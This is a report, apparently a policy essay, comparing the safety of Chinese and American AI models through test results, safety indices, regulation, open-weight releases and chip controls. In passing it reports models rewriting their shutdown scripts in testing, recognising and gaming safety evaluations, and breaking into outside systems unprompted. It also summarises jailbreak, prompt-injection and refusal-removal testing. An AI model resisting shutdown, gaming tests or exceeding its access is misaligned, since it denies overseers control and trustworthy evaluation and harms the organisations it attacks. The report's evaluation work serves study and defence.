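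Visitors to the same conference can form different impressions. After the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Graylin and colleagues concluded that proposals about loss of control were unlikely to win support in China, and that cooperation against malicious users was more promising. Labenz, who was also there, heard people talk constantly about whether they could keep AI agents under control. This may be partly because he met different people, as he had also attended the launch of an AI safety center at Tsinghua. He says his contacts were mostly English speakers, and organizers kept him out of some of the most candid meetings because he was a podcaster.

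Some evidence is less affected by these pressures. Yao Shunyu gave up a job at Anthropic partly over its statements on China, which suggests that he was not just trying to please an audience. What people do at work is also informative. The executives who said they cared about catastrophic risks told their visitors that they received a daily report on the American safety debate from an AI agent. And Chinese researchers published 50 to 60 papers a month on AI safety by mid-2026, up from a couple a month in 2023, according to a database that Cognitive Revolution cites. Some of them may have picked the subject because it attracts funding, but writing a paper takes months, far more effort than agreeing with a foreign guest.

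## Whether AI built in China is more dangerous

A lab whose researchers sincerely worry about AI risk can still release a dangerous model. When Americans call Chinese AI dangerous, they may mean that Chinese models have weaker safeguards, that Chinese developers take less care, or that the Chinese state would misuse advanced AI. Testers can measure safeguards fairly directly, and anyone can check what developers publish about their precautions, but claims about what the state would do with stronger AI are forecasts.

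American policy documents often combine these claims. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls advanced Chinese AI "a serious and growing threat" to national security, partly because at least seven Chinese developers now make very capable systems. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compared Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked well. Both concerns are partly about how good the products are. In Huxiu's *US Hawks' Report Makes a Rare Admission of "Losing on Two Fronts"* (2026), Chinese editors who translated the CNAS report told readers that its various "threats" ultimately served to lobby for suppressing China. Tests of the models are better evidence of how dangerous they are than either side's account of the other's motives.

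### Tests of the models

To protect a model, developers train it to refuse certain requests and add filters that check what users ask and what the model answers. Someone who downloads the weights gets the model with its refusal training but not the filters, which run on the developer's servers.

Concordia AI, a safety organization based in Beijing, runs the broadest comparison of Chinese and American models. *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* describes how the comparison began in 2025 with models from 15 developers. By July 2026 it covered 47 frontier models in five risk areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks, manipulation and loss of control. Concordia combines the results of many benchmarks into a capability score and a safety score for each model. Where possible, it tests models through the developer's own online service, including any filters.

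According to Cognitive Revolution, the safety scores of the closed models, which are mostly American, roughly kept up with their capability scores, as Zhou Bowen recommends. The safety scores of the open models, which are mostly Chinese, tended to lag behind. This comparison can't fully separate the effect of being Chinese from the effect of being open.

FAR.AI, an American research organization, tests safeguards by trying to break them instead of scoring them on fixed questions. Its head, Adam Gleave, told Labenz that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were the hardest to jailbreak, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok were easier, and Chinese models were easier still. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) describes attacks on the built-in safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro using requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. It calls the safeguards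 brittle and the results "stark".

The US government has a testing office of its own, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives a more mixed picture of what was then probably the most capable open model:

- Cyberattacks. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when testers used the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. But when CAISI gave it ten longer tasks that involved developing attacks on a component of the Chrome browser, without stating a malicious purpose, it never refused.

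- Biology. The model answered sensitive questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models did. Other Chinese models answered them more often still.

- Hijacking. An attacker can hide instructions in an email or document that an AI agent will read. None of the public attacks of this type worked on GLM-5.2. Against attacks that CAISI's software kept refining, it held out longer than other open models but not as long as the American ones.

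CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers without added filters, while it tested the American models with their filters on. That is a realistic test of what a criminal gets by downloading GLM-5.2, but it probably understates the protection on Z.ai's own service. CAISI acknowledged that testing that service might have given different results.

CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July and reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack the testers asked for, but it was much worse at these attacks than the leading American models. In 41 attempts to exploit browser flaws, K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, while the best American models did so 20 times on average. In a simulated company network with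 32 steps to a full takeover, K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5.

A model's danger depends on its abilities and its safeguards. K3 completed the network attack once in ten tries, so someone who already had access to the network of a small, badly defended company could use it to do real damage. The strongest American models could do more damage, but an attacker would first have to get past their safeguards.

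The most detailed recent evidence concerns DeepSeek. In November 2026 it paid for an outside test, published as Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). Concordia designed and interpreted the tests, DeepSeek had no power to revise the findings, and the two had agreed the fee in advance. Fan (2026), in *DeepSeek Without Guardrails Rewrites Shutdown Script in 40 Percent of Cases*, gives the main figures:

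- Without filters, the model rewrote the script meant to shut it down in 40 percent of the relevant test cases. With filters on, the figure was 12 percent.

- Jailbreaks that adapted to the model's defenses cut its safety scores by about 40 to 65 points out of 100. Adding filters won back between 18 and 47 points.

- The model's dangerous capabilities were below the best in all five risk areas. It had little ability to copy or improve itself, and it could not carry out a complete attack on a real online target alone. On some biology measures, however, it did better than the human baseline.

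Concordia also judged this version considerably safer than its predecessor. In October, AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) had reported on tests that also found better controls than before, though the model could still disable shutdown software.

All of these scores may make the models look safer than they are, because a model that recognizes a test can behave better in it than it would in use. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that within a few months, Chinese models had gone from almost never noticing tests to noticing them nearly as often as American models. Concordia also saw DeepSeek's model recognize tests and urged caution in interpreting the shutdown results.

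The US government has also published less evidence than it could have. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security's *Test Standardize Restrict Chinese AI* that CAISI had tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months.

### Whether two American companies explain the gap

Labenz accepts that Chinese models have weaker safeguards, but he thinks that American companies other than OpenAI and Anthropic are only slightly ahead of Chinese ones in this respect. Anthropic sponsors his program, and the episode in which he said this included an advertisement for Claude. He told listeners that he had paid for his own trip and had no financial conflict. His claim reflects well on Anthropic's safety work but weakens the company's case that Chinese labs are unusually careless.

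CAISI's safeguard tests can't settle the matter, because every American model in them came from OpenAI or Anthropic. Gleave's ranking partly supports Labenz, since Gemini and Grok are also easier to break, but it still puts the Chinese models last.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) allows a rough numerical check. Seven reviewers, including Zeng Yi and Stuart Russell, graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to June 3. An overall score of 4.0 corresponds to an A. "Current harms" covers benchmark results on model safety, privacy, past incidents and military use.

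| Company | Home country | Overall score | Current harms | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | US-owned | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | US | 1.32 | D- | C- |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | C- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | C- | D- |
| xAI | US | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | D- | F |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F |

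The five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74, a gap of 1.04 points. Without OpenAI and Anthropic, the American average falls to 1.33 and the gap to 0.59. The two companies therefore account for a little under half of the difference in overall practice, which is less than Labenz suggests. Most of the remaining gap comes from Google DeepMind, and excluding it as well would reduce the gap to about a quarter of a point.

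Labenz's claim holds up better on current harms. Converting the letter grades back into numbers gives an average of about 0.9 for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and about 1.4 for the Chinese companies. This category reflects how models behave more closely than the overall score does, though it also includes matters unrelated to safeguards.

Leaving OpenAI and Anthropic out of the American average helps show whether nationality causes the gap. It is less useful for deciding which models to worry about, because these two companies make the most capable American models. Very large numbers of people use those models, so they most need good protection.

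### How much care Chinese developers take

Concordia's *State of AI Safety in China*, which covers the year to June 2026, reviewed ten major Chinese companies. According to Cognitive Revolution, five had recently published a safety evaluation alongside a model, though not with every release. In May, Anthropic cited an older count of 3 labs out of 13. The samples differ, so the two figures don't prove that disclosure has improved.

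Counting models instead of companies gives a much worse result. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models released by nine Chinese developers between 2021 and September 2026. SemiAnalysis could match published safety results to only 31 of them, or 3.6 percent, and only nine of those had results available by launch day. The count goes back to 2021, when models could do far less harm. Companies may also have run tests without publishing them, but outsiders can't use unpublished results to decide whether to trust a model.

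Labenz found that established companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and Ant Group tended to do more safety work than the start-ups. He was not sure why. They may have more to lose if they anger the government, or more money to spend on safety.

Chinese research on AI safety has grown much faster than disclosure. Labenz estimates that researchers in the United States and other English-speaking countries publish between 50 and a few hundred AI safety papers a month, so China's 50 to 60 is no longer a tiny share. The subjects are also similar, including models that copy themselves, deceive people, or fake good behavior in tests. But academic research on these subjects doesn't protect anyone until companies use it.

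Companies have a patchy record of keeping their promises. In December 2024, DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed voluntary commitments that Singer called "a surprising consensus" between leading developers in China and the United States, according to China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025). Yet two DeepSeek managers reportedly told a visitor in June 2026 that the company did no red teaming.

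Companies from several countries had already made a more specific promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, to publish frameworks for handling severe risks from their models. By July 2026 the Chinese signatories had not done so, which Labenz considers a real failure. His best guess is that companies and officials in China both see setting standards as the government's job, so a company that published its own would be overstepping. The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute were less forgiving and described complete deference to the government as "complete passivity".

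American companies did publish frameworks, but the institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had since weakened or dropped their promises to pause on their own if a model came close to a dangerous limit. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Even a framework with a weak promise gives outsiders something to hold a company to, and most Chinese companies had not published one.

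DeepSeek changed its position on December 3, 2026, when it published a summary of its policy on severe risks. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026), DeepSeek compares each new model with its competitors in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, manipulation and loss of control.

- If the model is weaker than the best open model in an area, DeepSeek may release its weights after an ordinary safety assessment.

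- If it matches the best open model but not the best closed ones, the company must reduce the risks, and a new ethics committee of at least seven people must approve the release.

- If it matches the best closed models, DeepSeek may release the weights only if tests show a sufficient margin of safety.

DeepSeek will also test the model without filters before any open release. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) notes that the company relies on expert judgment rather than fixed numerical limits and has not promised to publish its full analysis of the riskiest models.

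The policy's main weakness is its comparison with competitors. Suppose a rival releases an open model that can help someone make a biological weapon. DeepSeek's next model could be almost as capable and still fall into the lowest category, because it is weaker than something already available. Labenz says Meta reasoned similarly, assuming that if a model of a given ability were going to cause a disaster, OpenAI's equivalent would have caused it a year earlier. That is less reassuring when the follower is only months behind and releases similar capabilities without the leader's filters.

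Other Chinese developers have also become more cautious. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported in the autumn of 2026 that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in stages, Moonshot had curbed Kimi's help with cyberattacks and ByteDance had set up a new safety department. In December MiniMax said its M4 model had broken published encryption schemes and attacked the company's own infrastructure during testing. MiniMax left some abilities out of the public version and would offer them only to selected Chinese research institutions, according to the Global Times report *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026). Anthropic had done something similar with Mythos Preview in April, but it matters a great deal to American security officials which Chinese institutions get access to M4's full abilities.

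### The "Western lens"

The Star's *Chinese AI firms defend safety practices, push back on Western criticism* reports that Chinese industry insiders replied to such criticism in February 2026. They stressed cultural context, saying that Chinese companies were reducing AI's risks in their own way and should not be judged through a Western lens.

This is a fair answer to some complaints. A company that deals with its regulator every week may be careful without publishing the kind of documents that the Future of Life Institute's grades reward. Countries also reasonably disagree about what a chatbot should say about religion or sex. But instructions for making a pathogen are as dangerous in China as in the United States, and so is a model that rewrites its shutdown script. Chinese testers have found some of the same weaknesses. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major think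 tank affiliated with the Chinese state concluded that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

### The American failures of 2026

Chinese critics can make a stronger reply by pointing out that the best-known cases in 2026 of AI systems getting out of their developers' control involved American models: OpenAI's swarm of agents and the Claude models that broke into other organizations' systems. Global Times used the Claude incidents in September to question American warnings about China. Labenz, who does not speak for the Chinese government, said he believed a person who did what these models reportedly did would have committed a felony.

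The incidents show that good safeguards against misuse don't guarantee control over a model's own actions. OpenAI and Anthropic do best at stopping users from getting harmful help, but in these incidents the models did harm that no user had asked for. A country that wants protection from runaway AI agents has at least as much reason to watch AI companies in San Francisco as those in Hangzhou.

The incidents at American companies are weaker evidence that Chinese labs are safer. American companies had the most capable agents, which can get further when something goes wrong, and Anthropic reported its own incidents. Chinese companies disclose much less, so a similar failure at one of them might never become public. The developer who told Colville that it was hard to stop his company's agents from hacking websites was describing an earlier stage of the same problem. MiniMax's account of M4 suggests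 that some Chinese models are now reaching the later stage.

### What Beijing regulates

China's regulation of AI is evidence against the argument that Chinese AI is more dangerous because the government does not care about safety. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, keeps a register of approved AI services. A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public goes through a provincial review and then a national one. For about six months in 2023, Chinese companies with models ready to launch had to wait while officials wrote the standards.

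Labenz also lists a ban on AI companions for minors, a quick official warning about the AI agent OpenClaw, and a draft law that would require monitoring for the mass production of malicious code. In a speech to the World AI Conference in July 2026, Xi Jinping said that safeguards against loss of control must improve "more rapidly" as AI advances. He called for legal, monitoring and emergency systems to "keep AI under human control". Labenz thought Xi sounded more worried about AI safety than any prominent American politician.

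People disagree about what Xi meant. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and the party has long used it to include the security of its own rule. A cynical reader will take "loss of control" to mean the party losing control of what people say and read. China Media Project argues that parts of the state's idea of AI safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report July 2026* cites research showing that China's technical standards for generative AI increasingly contain political requirements.

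Tests show that these requirements affect models' answers. When CAISI examined Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, it found heavy censorship in Chinese and relatively little in English, Spanish and Arabic. The censorship therefore harms Chinese speakers most directly.

But censorship doesn't explain all of the officials' concerns about AI. According to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, an official report recommends "system intervention mechanisms" for AI agents, which officials wouldn't need if they cared only about censorship. The regulator has also warned that AI could help someone misuse biology. However, the state-affiliated think tank that tested coding models ranks loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it considers the danger unlikely in the near term.

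The same institutions often handle both frontier AI safety and political control of what chatbots say. Zhou Bowen chairs the national group that writes AI safety standards, and at its first meeting he urged members to anticipate frontier risks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* records that one of his vice-chairs comes from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. Such a group can sincerely want to keep AI agents from escaping and also want chatbots to avoid discussing Tiananmen.

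### What Beijing could misuse

A government that can hold back a launch for six months can also make a company cooperate. That power is reassuring to people worried about reckless start-ups, but it alarms those who fear the party. Anthropic's argument relies on the surveillance of Xinjiang, which shows that the party has already used technology for repression on a huge scale.

Software flaws are another concern. Since September 2021, Chinese rules have required companies to report security flaws in their network products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about them. The official purpose is to get the flaws fixed, but the rule also gives the state early knowledge of weaknesses that its hackers could exploit before a fix exists. AI models that find flaws by the thousand would make this knowledge much more valuable.

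The American government also wants AI for military purposes. According to the Future of Life Institute, the American campaign against Iran used AI-assisted targeting, and reviewers criticized Anthropic over a reported link to a strike on a school. Amodei conceded that he did not know how the military had used Claude in one such strike. American officials accuse leading Chinese companies of military ties, which Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai deny.

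Containment advocates can point out that Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The company lost the contract, but it survived and could argue its case in public. It is hard to imagine DeepSeek openly refusing a similar demand from the Chinese military. This difference supports the claim that the Chinese state would face less resistance if it misused AI, but it doesn't show that American companies or courts would always stop their own government.

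### Open weights inside and outside China

Chinese regulation applies mainly to services, and the argument for this is sensible. Several people in China told Labenz that the largest models now have trillions of parameters, so a disturbed teenager cannot run one on a laptop. A business has to run it, and officials can regulate the business. If a released model turned out to be dangerous, Beijing could order cloud companies to stop hosting it and websites to remove it. Labenz thinks officials could even find a hidden data center by its electricity use.

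This also helps explain why Beijing has allowed its companies to give away their best models. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reports that in July Xi told the World AI Conference to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers that officials did not consider the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. Open models spread Chinese technology around the world and win goodwill from the people who build on it.

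Other countries can't recall a model in this way. Anyone abroad who has copied the weights can leave off the filters and can also remove the model's trained refusals, a procedure CAISI calls "abliteration". The refusals measured in the original model are therefore only the first obstacle to misuse. A criminal gang or a hostile government can rent enough chips to run K3.

Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator. People discovered only after its release that it could produce sexual images of children. Its distributors eventually withdrew the model, but copies still circulate. The article says an earlier DeepSeek model, V3.2, was probably too weak to be dangerous, but argues that developers need to test models before release because they can't undo a release.

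A mistake would be worst in biology, and borders would give China little protection from it. According to Huxiu, CNAS reported that DeepSeek's R1, which anyone can download, scored 38.6 percent on a virology test on which people averaged 22.6 percent. The result suggests that developers should measure this ability carefully before each open release. It doesn't mean that R1 can guide a novice to a weapon, because growing a virus in a laboratory takes much more than answering questions.

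Open weights also help defenders. A hospital can run a model on its own computers to look for weaknesses without sending private data abroad, and independent researchers can study the model in ways a closed service does not permit. DeepSeek makes both arguments in its policy. They are good reasons to release models that can do only limited harm, but they become less persuasive as the possible harm grows.

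The same is true outside China. Meta released its Llama models in the same way, and an American model with open weights would be just as hard to recall. Chinese companies matter more now because they release more of the strongest open models.

### What "inherently" would require

The weaknesses in Chinese models don't make AI built in China inherently dangerous, because they come from training, filters and decisions about release, which a developer can change. DeepSeek's August model was safer than its April model, and filters made it safer still. Nobody proposes to contain France, although the French company Mistral scored below every Chinese company in the safety index.

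The House committee warns that Chinese models can differ from others "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". If Beijing made companies hide instructions in their models' weights, every Chinese model would deserve suspicion, however well it did in tests. But the possibility that tests would miss such instructions is not evidence that they exist. Investigators would need to find the instructions, or an order to insert them, and the evaluations by CAISI, FAR.AI and Concordia measured other things.

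The concern about the Chinese state is the hardest to dismiss, because it applies to every company under the party's authority and engineers cannot remove it with better filters. However, the concern is about who can use advanced AI, and where a model was built is a poor guide to that. The Chinese military could run an American open model on its own servers, and a Brazilian hospital that runs GLM-5.2 on its own computers gives the party no new power over anyone. The evidence supports treating most Chinese models as easier to misuse than those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and it gives good reason to fear what the party might do with much stronger AI, but it does not support calling AI dangerous because Chinese people built it.

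## Whether chip controls and access bans make AI safer

People who fear what the Chinese Communist Party would do with stronger AI still have to ask whether American restrictions make anyone safer. Supporters and critics of the restrictions often confuse this with whether the restrictions slow Chinese AI. Supporters say the policy works when a Chinese executive complains about a chip shortage, and critics say it has failed when a strong Chinese model appears. Both arguments are about the speed of Chinese AI development, and neither shows whether slowing it improves safety.

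### What Chinese lab leaders say about chips

On January 10, 2026, Tsinghua University and Z.ai held the AGI-Next conference in Beijing. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) translates much of the discussion. The moderator asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years.

Lin Junyang, the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance at 20 percent and called that very optimistic. He thought the United States might have 10 to 100 times as much compute as China. He said American labs devoted a huge amount of their compute to research on the next generation of models, while his team used most of its compute to serve existing customers. Yao Shunyu of Tencent (the former OpenAI researcher, not the physicist of the same name who left Anthropic) was more hopeful, but named lithography machines, which print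 the circuits on chips, as one of China's main bottlenecks. Tang Jie of Z.ai said Chinese successes with open models had made people feel better than they should, and warned that the gap with American models "might still be widening".

These speakers also blamed things other than chips. Yao thought Chinese researchers preferred safe problems to risky new ideas, and that Chinese businesses were less willing to pay for software. Lin saw some advantage in having few chips, since a lab then has to design its algorithms and hardware systems to work well together.

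Lab leaders would benefit if the controls were lifted, but these men were speaking at a Chinese event, where exaggerating the shortage would do little to influence Washington. Visitors heard similar things that spring. Kevin Xu wrote in Interconnected that researchers' "jaws literally dropped" when his group told them roughly how many GPUs OpenAI had per researcher. One founder told Afra Wang that companies were required to buy Huawei chips but that his did not use them, according to *Mandate of AI*.

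### How large the compute gap is

In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimated that Chinese companies had owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. By October 27, 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, about 10 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 had ended up in China and 72 percent in the United States.

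Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), also from April, estimated that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of all the compute in the country. The 90 percent range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million. In January 2025, Amodei had accepted that China could smuggle tens of thousands of chips but not millions. Epoch's central estimate is about 466,000 physical chips, so he seems to have underestimated smuggling, though even the top of Epoch's range is only about 1.1 million chips.

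Chinese factories cannot yet make enough AI chips to replace those blocked by US export controls. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would produce the equivalent of 880,000 Nvidia H100 chips that year, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million. Huawei's best chip has about half the computing performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei's production is limited mainly by the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which the United States also restricts, and the company has relied on stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory. To compensate for its weaker chips, Huawei links up to 8,192 of them into one system.

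Export controls are only one cause of the shortage. After Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 again in 2025, Beijing restricted imports of the chip. Chinese companies also have less money to spend. Epoch estimates that, as of October 2026, the six leading ones earned about a tenth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined AI revenue. They would probably have had fewer chips than their American rivals under any export policy.

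But the controls still keep a lot of compute out of China. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimated that exporting three million H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more compute than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029. The council used this estimate to argue for keeping the controls.

### What a lab loses with half its chips

Some labs told Xu that they split their compute 3:1:1 among research experiments, pre-training and post-training. Others said that about half their compute went to research. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a vast body of text. In post-training, developers teach the model to follow instructions and use tools.

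Suppose that a lab has 10,000 chips, and that a large pre-training run occupies 2,000 of them for three months. The numbers are invented, but they show the choices a lab faces when it loses half its supply:

| Use | 10,000 chips | 5,000 chips, same split | 5,000 chips, training protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 6,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Pre-training | 2,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Post-training | 2,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
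| Large training runs a year | 4 | 2 | 4 |

If the lab keeps the same split between research and training, it can try half as many ideas and complete two large runs a year instead of four. If it keeps all four runs, it loses five-sixths of its research. Its next few models may arrive on time, but it will have fewer new ideas to put into them. According to Xu, Chinese labs put research first because small experiments improve the odds that an expensive training run will succeed.

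Better methods can make up for missing chips. Amodei estimated in January 2025 that they cut the cost of a given level of ability about fourfold a year, or by half every six months. At that rate, a lab with 5,000 chips would reach any given level about six months later than it would with 10,000.

### How far behind Chinese models are

By the same calculation, a lab with a tenth of its rival's compute would be about 20 months behind, but most measured gaps are much smaller.

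Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of ability, and CAISI has its own combined measure. Epoch has also compared open models with closed ones, including a separate comparison of hacking ability listed in its *Leading AI companies*. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, two Americans gave personal estimates. Jordan Schneider, the founder of ChinaTalk, gave his in an interview with Mallaby, in *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models. It's About Compute*, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gave his in *On Kimi K3*. The most recent figure is a forecast in Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026).

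| Date | Comparison | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2023 | Chinese models and the American frontier (Epoch AI) | 7 on average, between 4 and 14 |
| May 1, 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier (CAISI) | About 8 |
| May 29, 2026 | Best open and closed models since January (Epoch AI) | 4 on average |
| July 2026 | Chinese models after K3 (Schneider) | 5 to 6 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (Mowshowitz) | At least 4, probably 6 |
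| October 16, 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.3 (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 |
| November 27, 2026 | Forecast for Chinese models (Ahmed) | Up to 9 |

Some people think the gap between American and Chinese AI has almost closed. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a test of building web pages and other software that users see. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* quoted Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute as writing that China had "caught up". In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at about 3 percent, the smallest on record. But a model can do well on one kind of test and badly on another, and K3 did badly when American and British testers asked it to carry out cyberattacks.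 A 3 percent gap in scores may also represent several months of work, because the last few points on a test are often the hardest to gain.

Schneider recalled that the gap between Chinese labs and the frontier had been 18 months when OpenAI released ChatGPT, fell to nine, rose to 12 and was now perhaps six. On his figures, Chinese labs are closer to the frontier after nearly four years of chip controls than they were at the start. The labs might have caught up completely without the controls, so this doesn't prove that the controls failed. But the controls have not produced the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants.

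### What V4, K3 and Huawei chips show

Moonshot, which developed K3, allegedly had access to Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips in Southeast Asia. People in the industry told Graylin and colleagues in July 2026 that China's frontier training still relied largely on such chips, through partners abroad. So although K3 is often cited as proof that Chinese labs can do without American chips, it is better evidence that the controls did not stop them from using those chips abroad. The remote-access rule of November 2026 aims to prevent this, but it is too new to have visible effects.

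One argument for the controls comes from DeepSeek V4. Wang had read that moving the model's training software from Nvidia to Huawei chips delayed its release. Engineers who spend months adapting to Huawei's hardware have less time to improve the model.

Some companies have nevertheless trained large models on Chinese chips, as Z.ai did with a version of GLM-5.2. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines the delivery company Meituan's claim that it trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Chinese labs have also learned to get more out of their chips. SemiAnalysis mentions that they process many users' requests together in large batches.

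Graylin concluded that the controls are a significant burden and that nobody has fully evaded them in frontier AI, but that tightening them further will achieve less because Chinese companies have adapted. That fits the evidence. The controls slow Chinese AI, probably by months rather than years, but nobody knows how large the gap would be without them.

### The distillation dispute

The gap may be smaller than the difference in compute suggests, partly because following takes fewer resources than leading. A lab that knows an approach works can skip many failed experiments. American officials and companies also accuse Chinese labs of distilling American models.

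In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for some 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could also reach. Schneider told Mallaby that after K3 came out in July, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly accused Moonshot of distillation. On September 8, 2026, the FBI and two other US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation in an advisory.

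These accusations came from a competitor and a rival government, but there is also evidence from China. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (November 17, 2026), and found that Chinese organizations were using the output of American models in increasingly sophisticated ways.

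China's commerce ministry called the September advisory groundless. Another Chinese reply was that the Americans were "the thief crying thief", accusing others of what they did themselves. In talks with the Americans in July, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique.

Distillation is standard practice. Companies use it to turn their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and it is not in itself illegal. Mallaby pointed out that Elon Musk had admitted to distilling a leading American lab's model, and said that the American start-up Thinking Machines had distilled a Chinese one. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers also build products on Chinese open models.

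Developers who release a model openly invite others to build on it, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competitors. Saying that everybody distills also does not answer the charge of opening thousands of false accounts. Schneider replied to Mallaby that he would let his brother take $20 from his wallet, but not a stranger on the subway. He was describing the American view, and a Chinese reader might fairly ask why a rival company should be treated like family because it is American.

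It is much harder to say how far distillation has narrowed the gap. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. None of them gave an estimate in months.

K3 provides some indirect evidence. Mowshowitz judged it "somewhat distilled" and thought it was closer to the American frontier in post-training than in pre-training. One would expect this from distillation, since a stronger model's answers mostly help with post-training. The Decoder suggested that distillation could also explain why K3 did so much worse at cyberattacks than at other tasks. American models refuse many such requests, so K3 would have had fewer of those answers to learn from. But K3 would have the same weakness if its training data contained little about hacking.

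A successful crackdown would better test whether distillation is the main reason Chinese labs keep up. If it is, they should fall behind once American companies block it. Ahmed's forecast of a nine-month gap relies partly on such a crackdown. But the United States tightened its chip rules in the same month, so it will be hard to tell which measure caused any change.

### What bans on access achieve

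Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers has had little visible effect on the people it was supposed to exclude. Almost every researcher the spring visitors met was using Claude through a workaround. The ban may make distillation slower and riskier, and it gives Anthropic clear grounds to close an account. But it works best against customers who obey the terms of service, and a company willing to open thousands of false accounts can ignore them.

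In July 2026 Amodei used similar reasoning to argue that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese open models would do little for security, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that he wanted chip controls, action against distillation and mandatory safety tests instead.

Cutting off access can also send customers to models with weaker safeguards. Mallaby said in July that Europeans were keen to use Chinese models because they did not want to depend entirely on the United States, which had allowed access to Fable 5 and then cut it off. This is one commentator's impression, and he gave no figures. If he is right, the June order pushed some users toward models with weaker safeguards than the ones it was meant to protect.

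### Whether the time gained makes anyone safer

A lead over China has one fairly well-supported benefit. If American companies are the first to build a model that finds software flaws, they can help fix those flaws before attackers get a similar tool, as Schneider argued to Mallaby. In Epoch's October comparison, the best open model was as good at hacking as the best closed models had been six or seven months earlier, which suggests how long the head start lasts. Firefox's developers have already used Mythos Preview to fix bugs during such a period. However, a hospital that never updates its software gains nothing from the delay.

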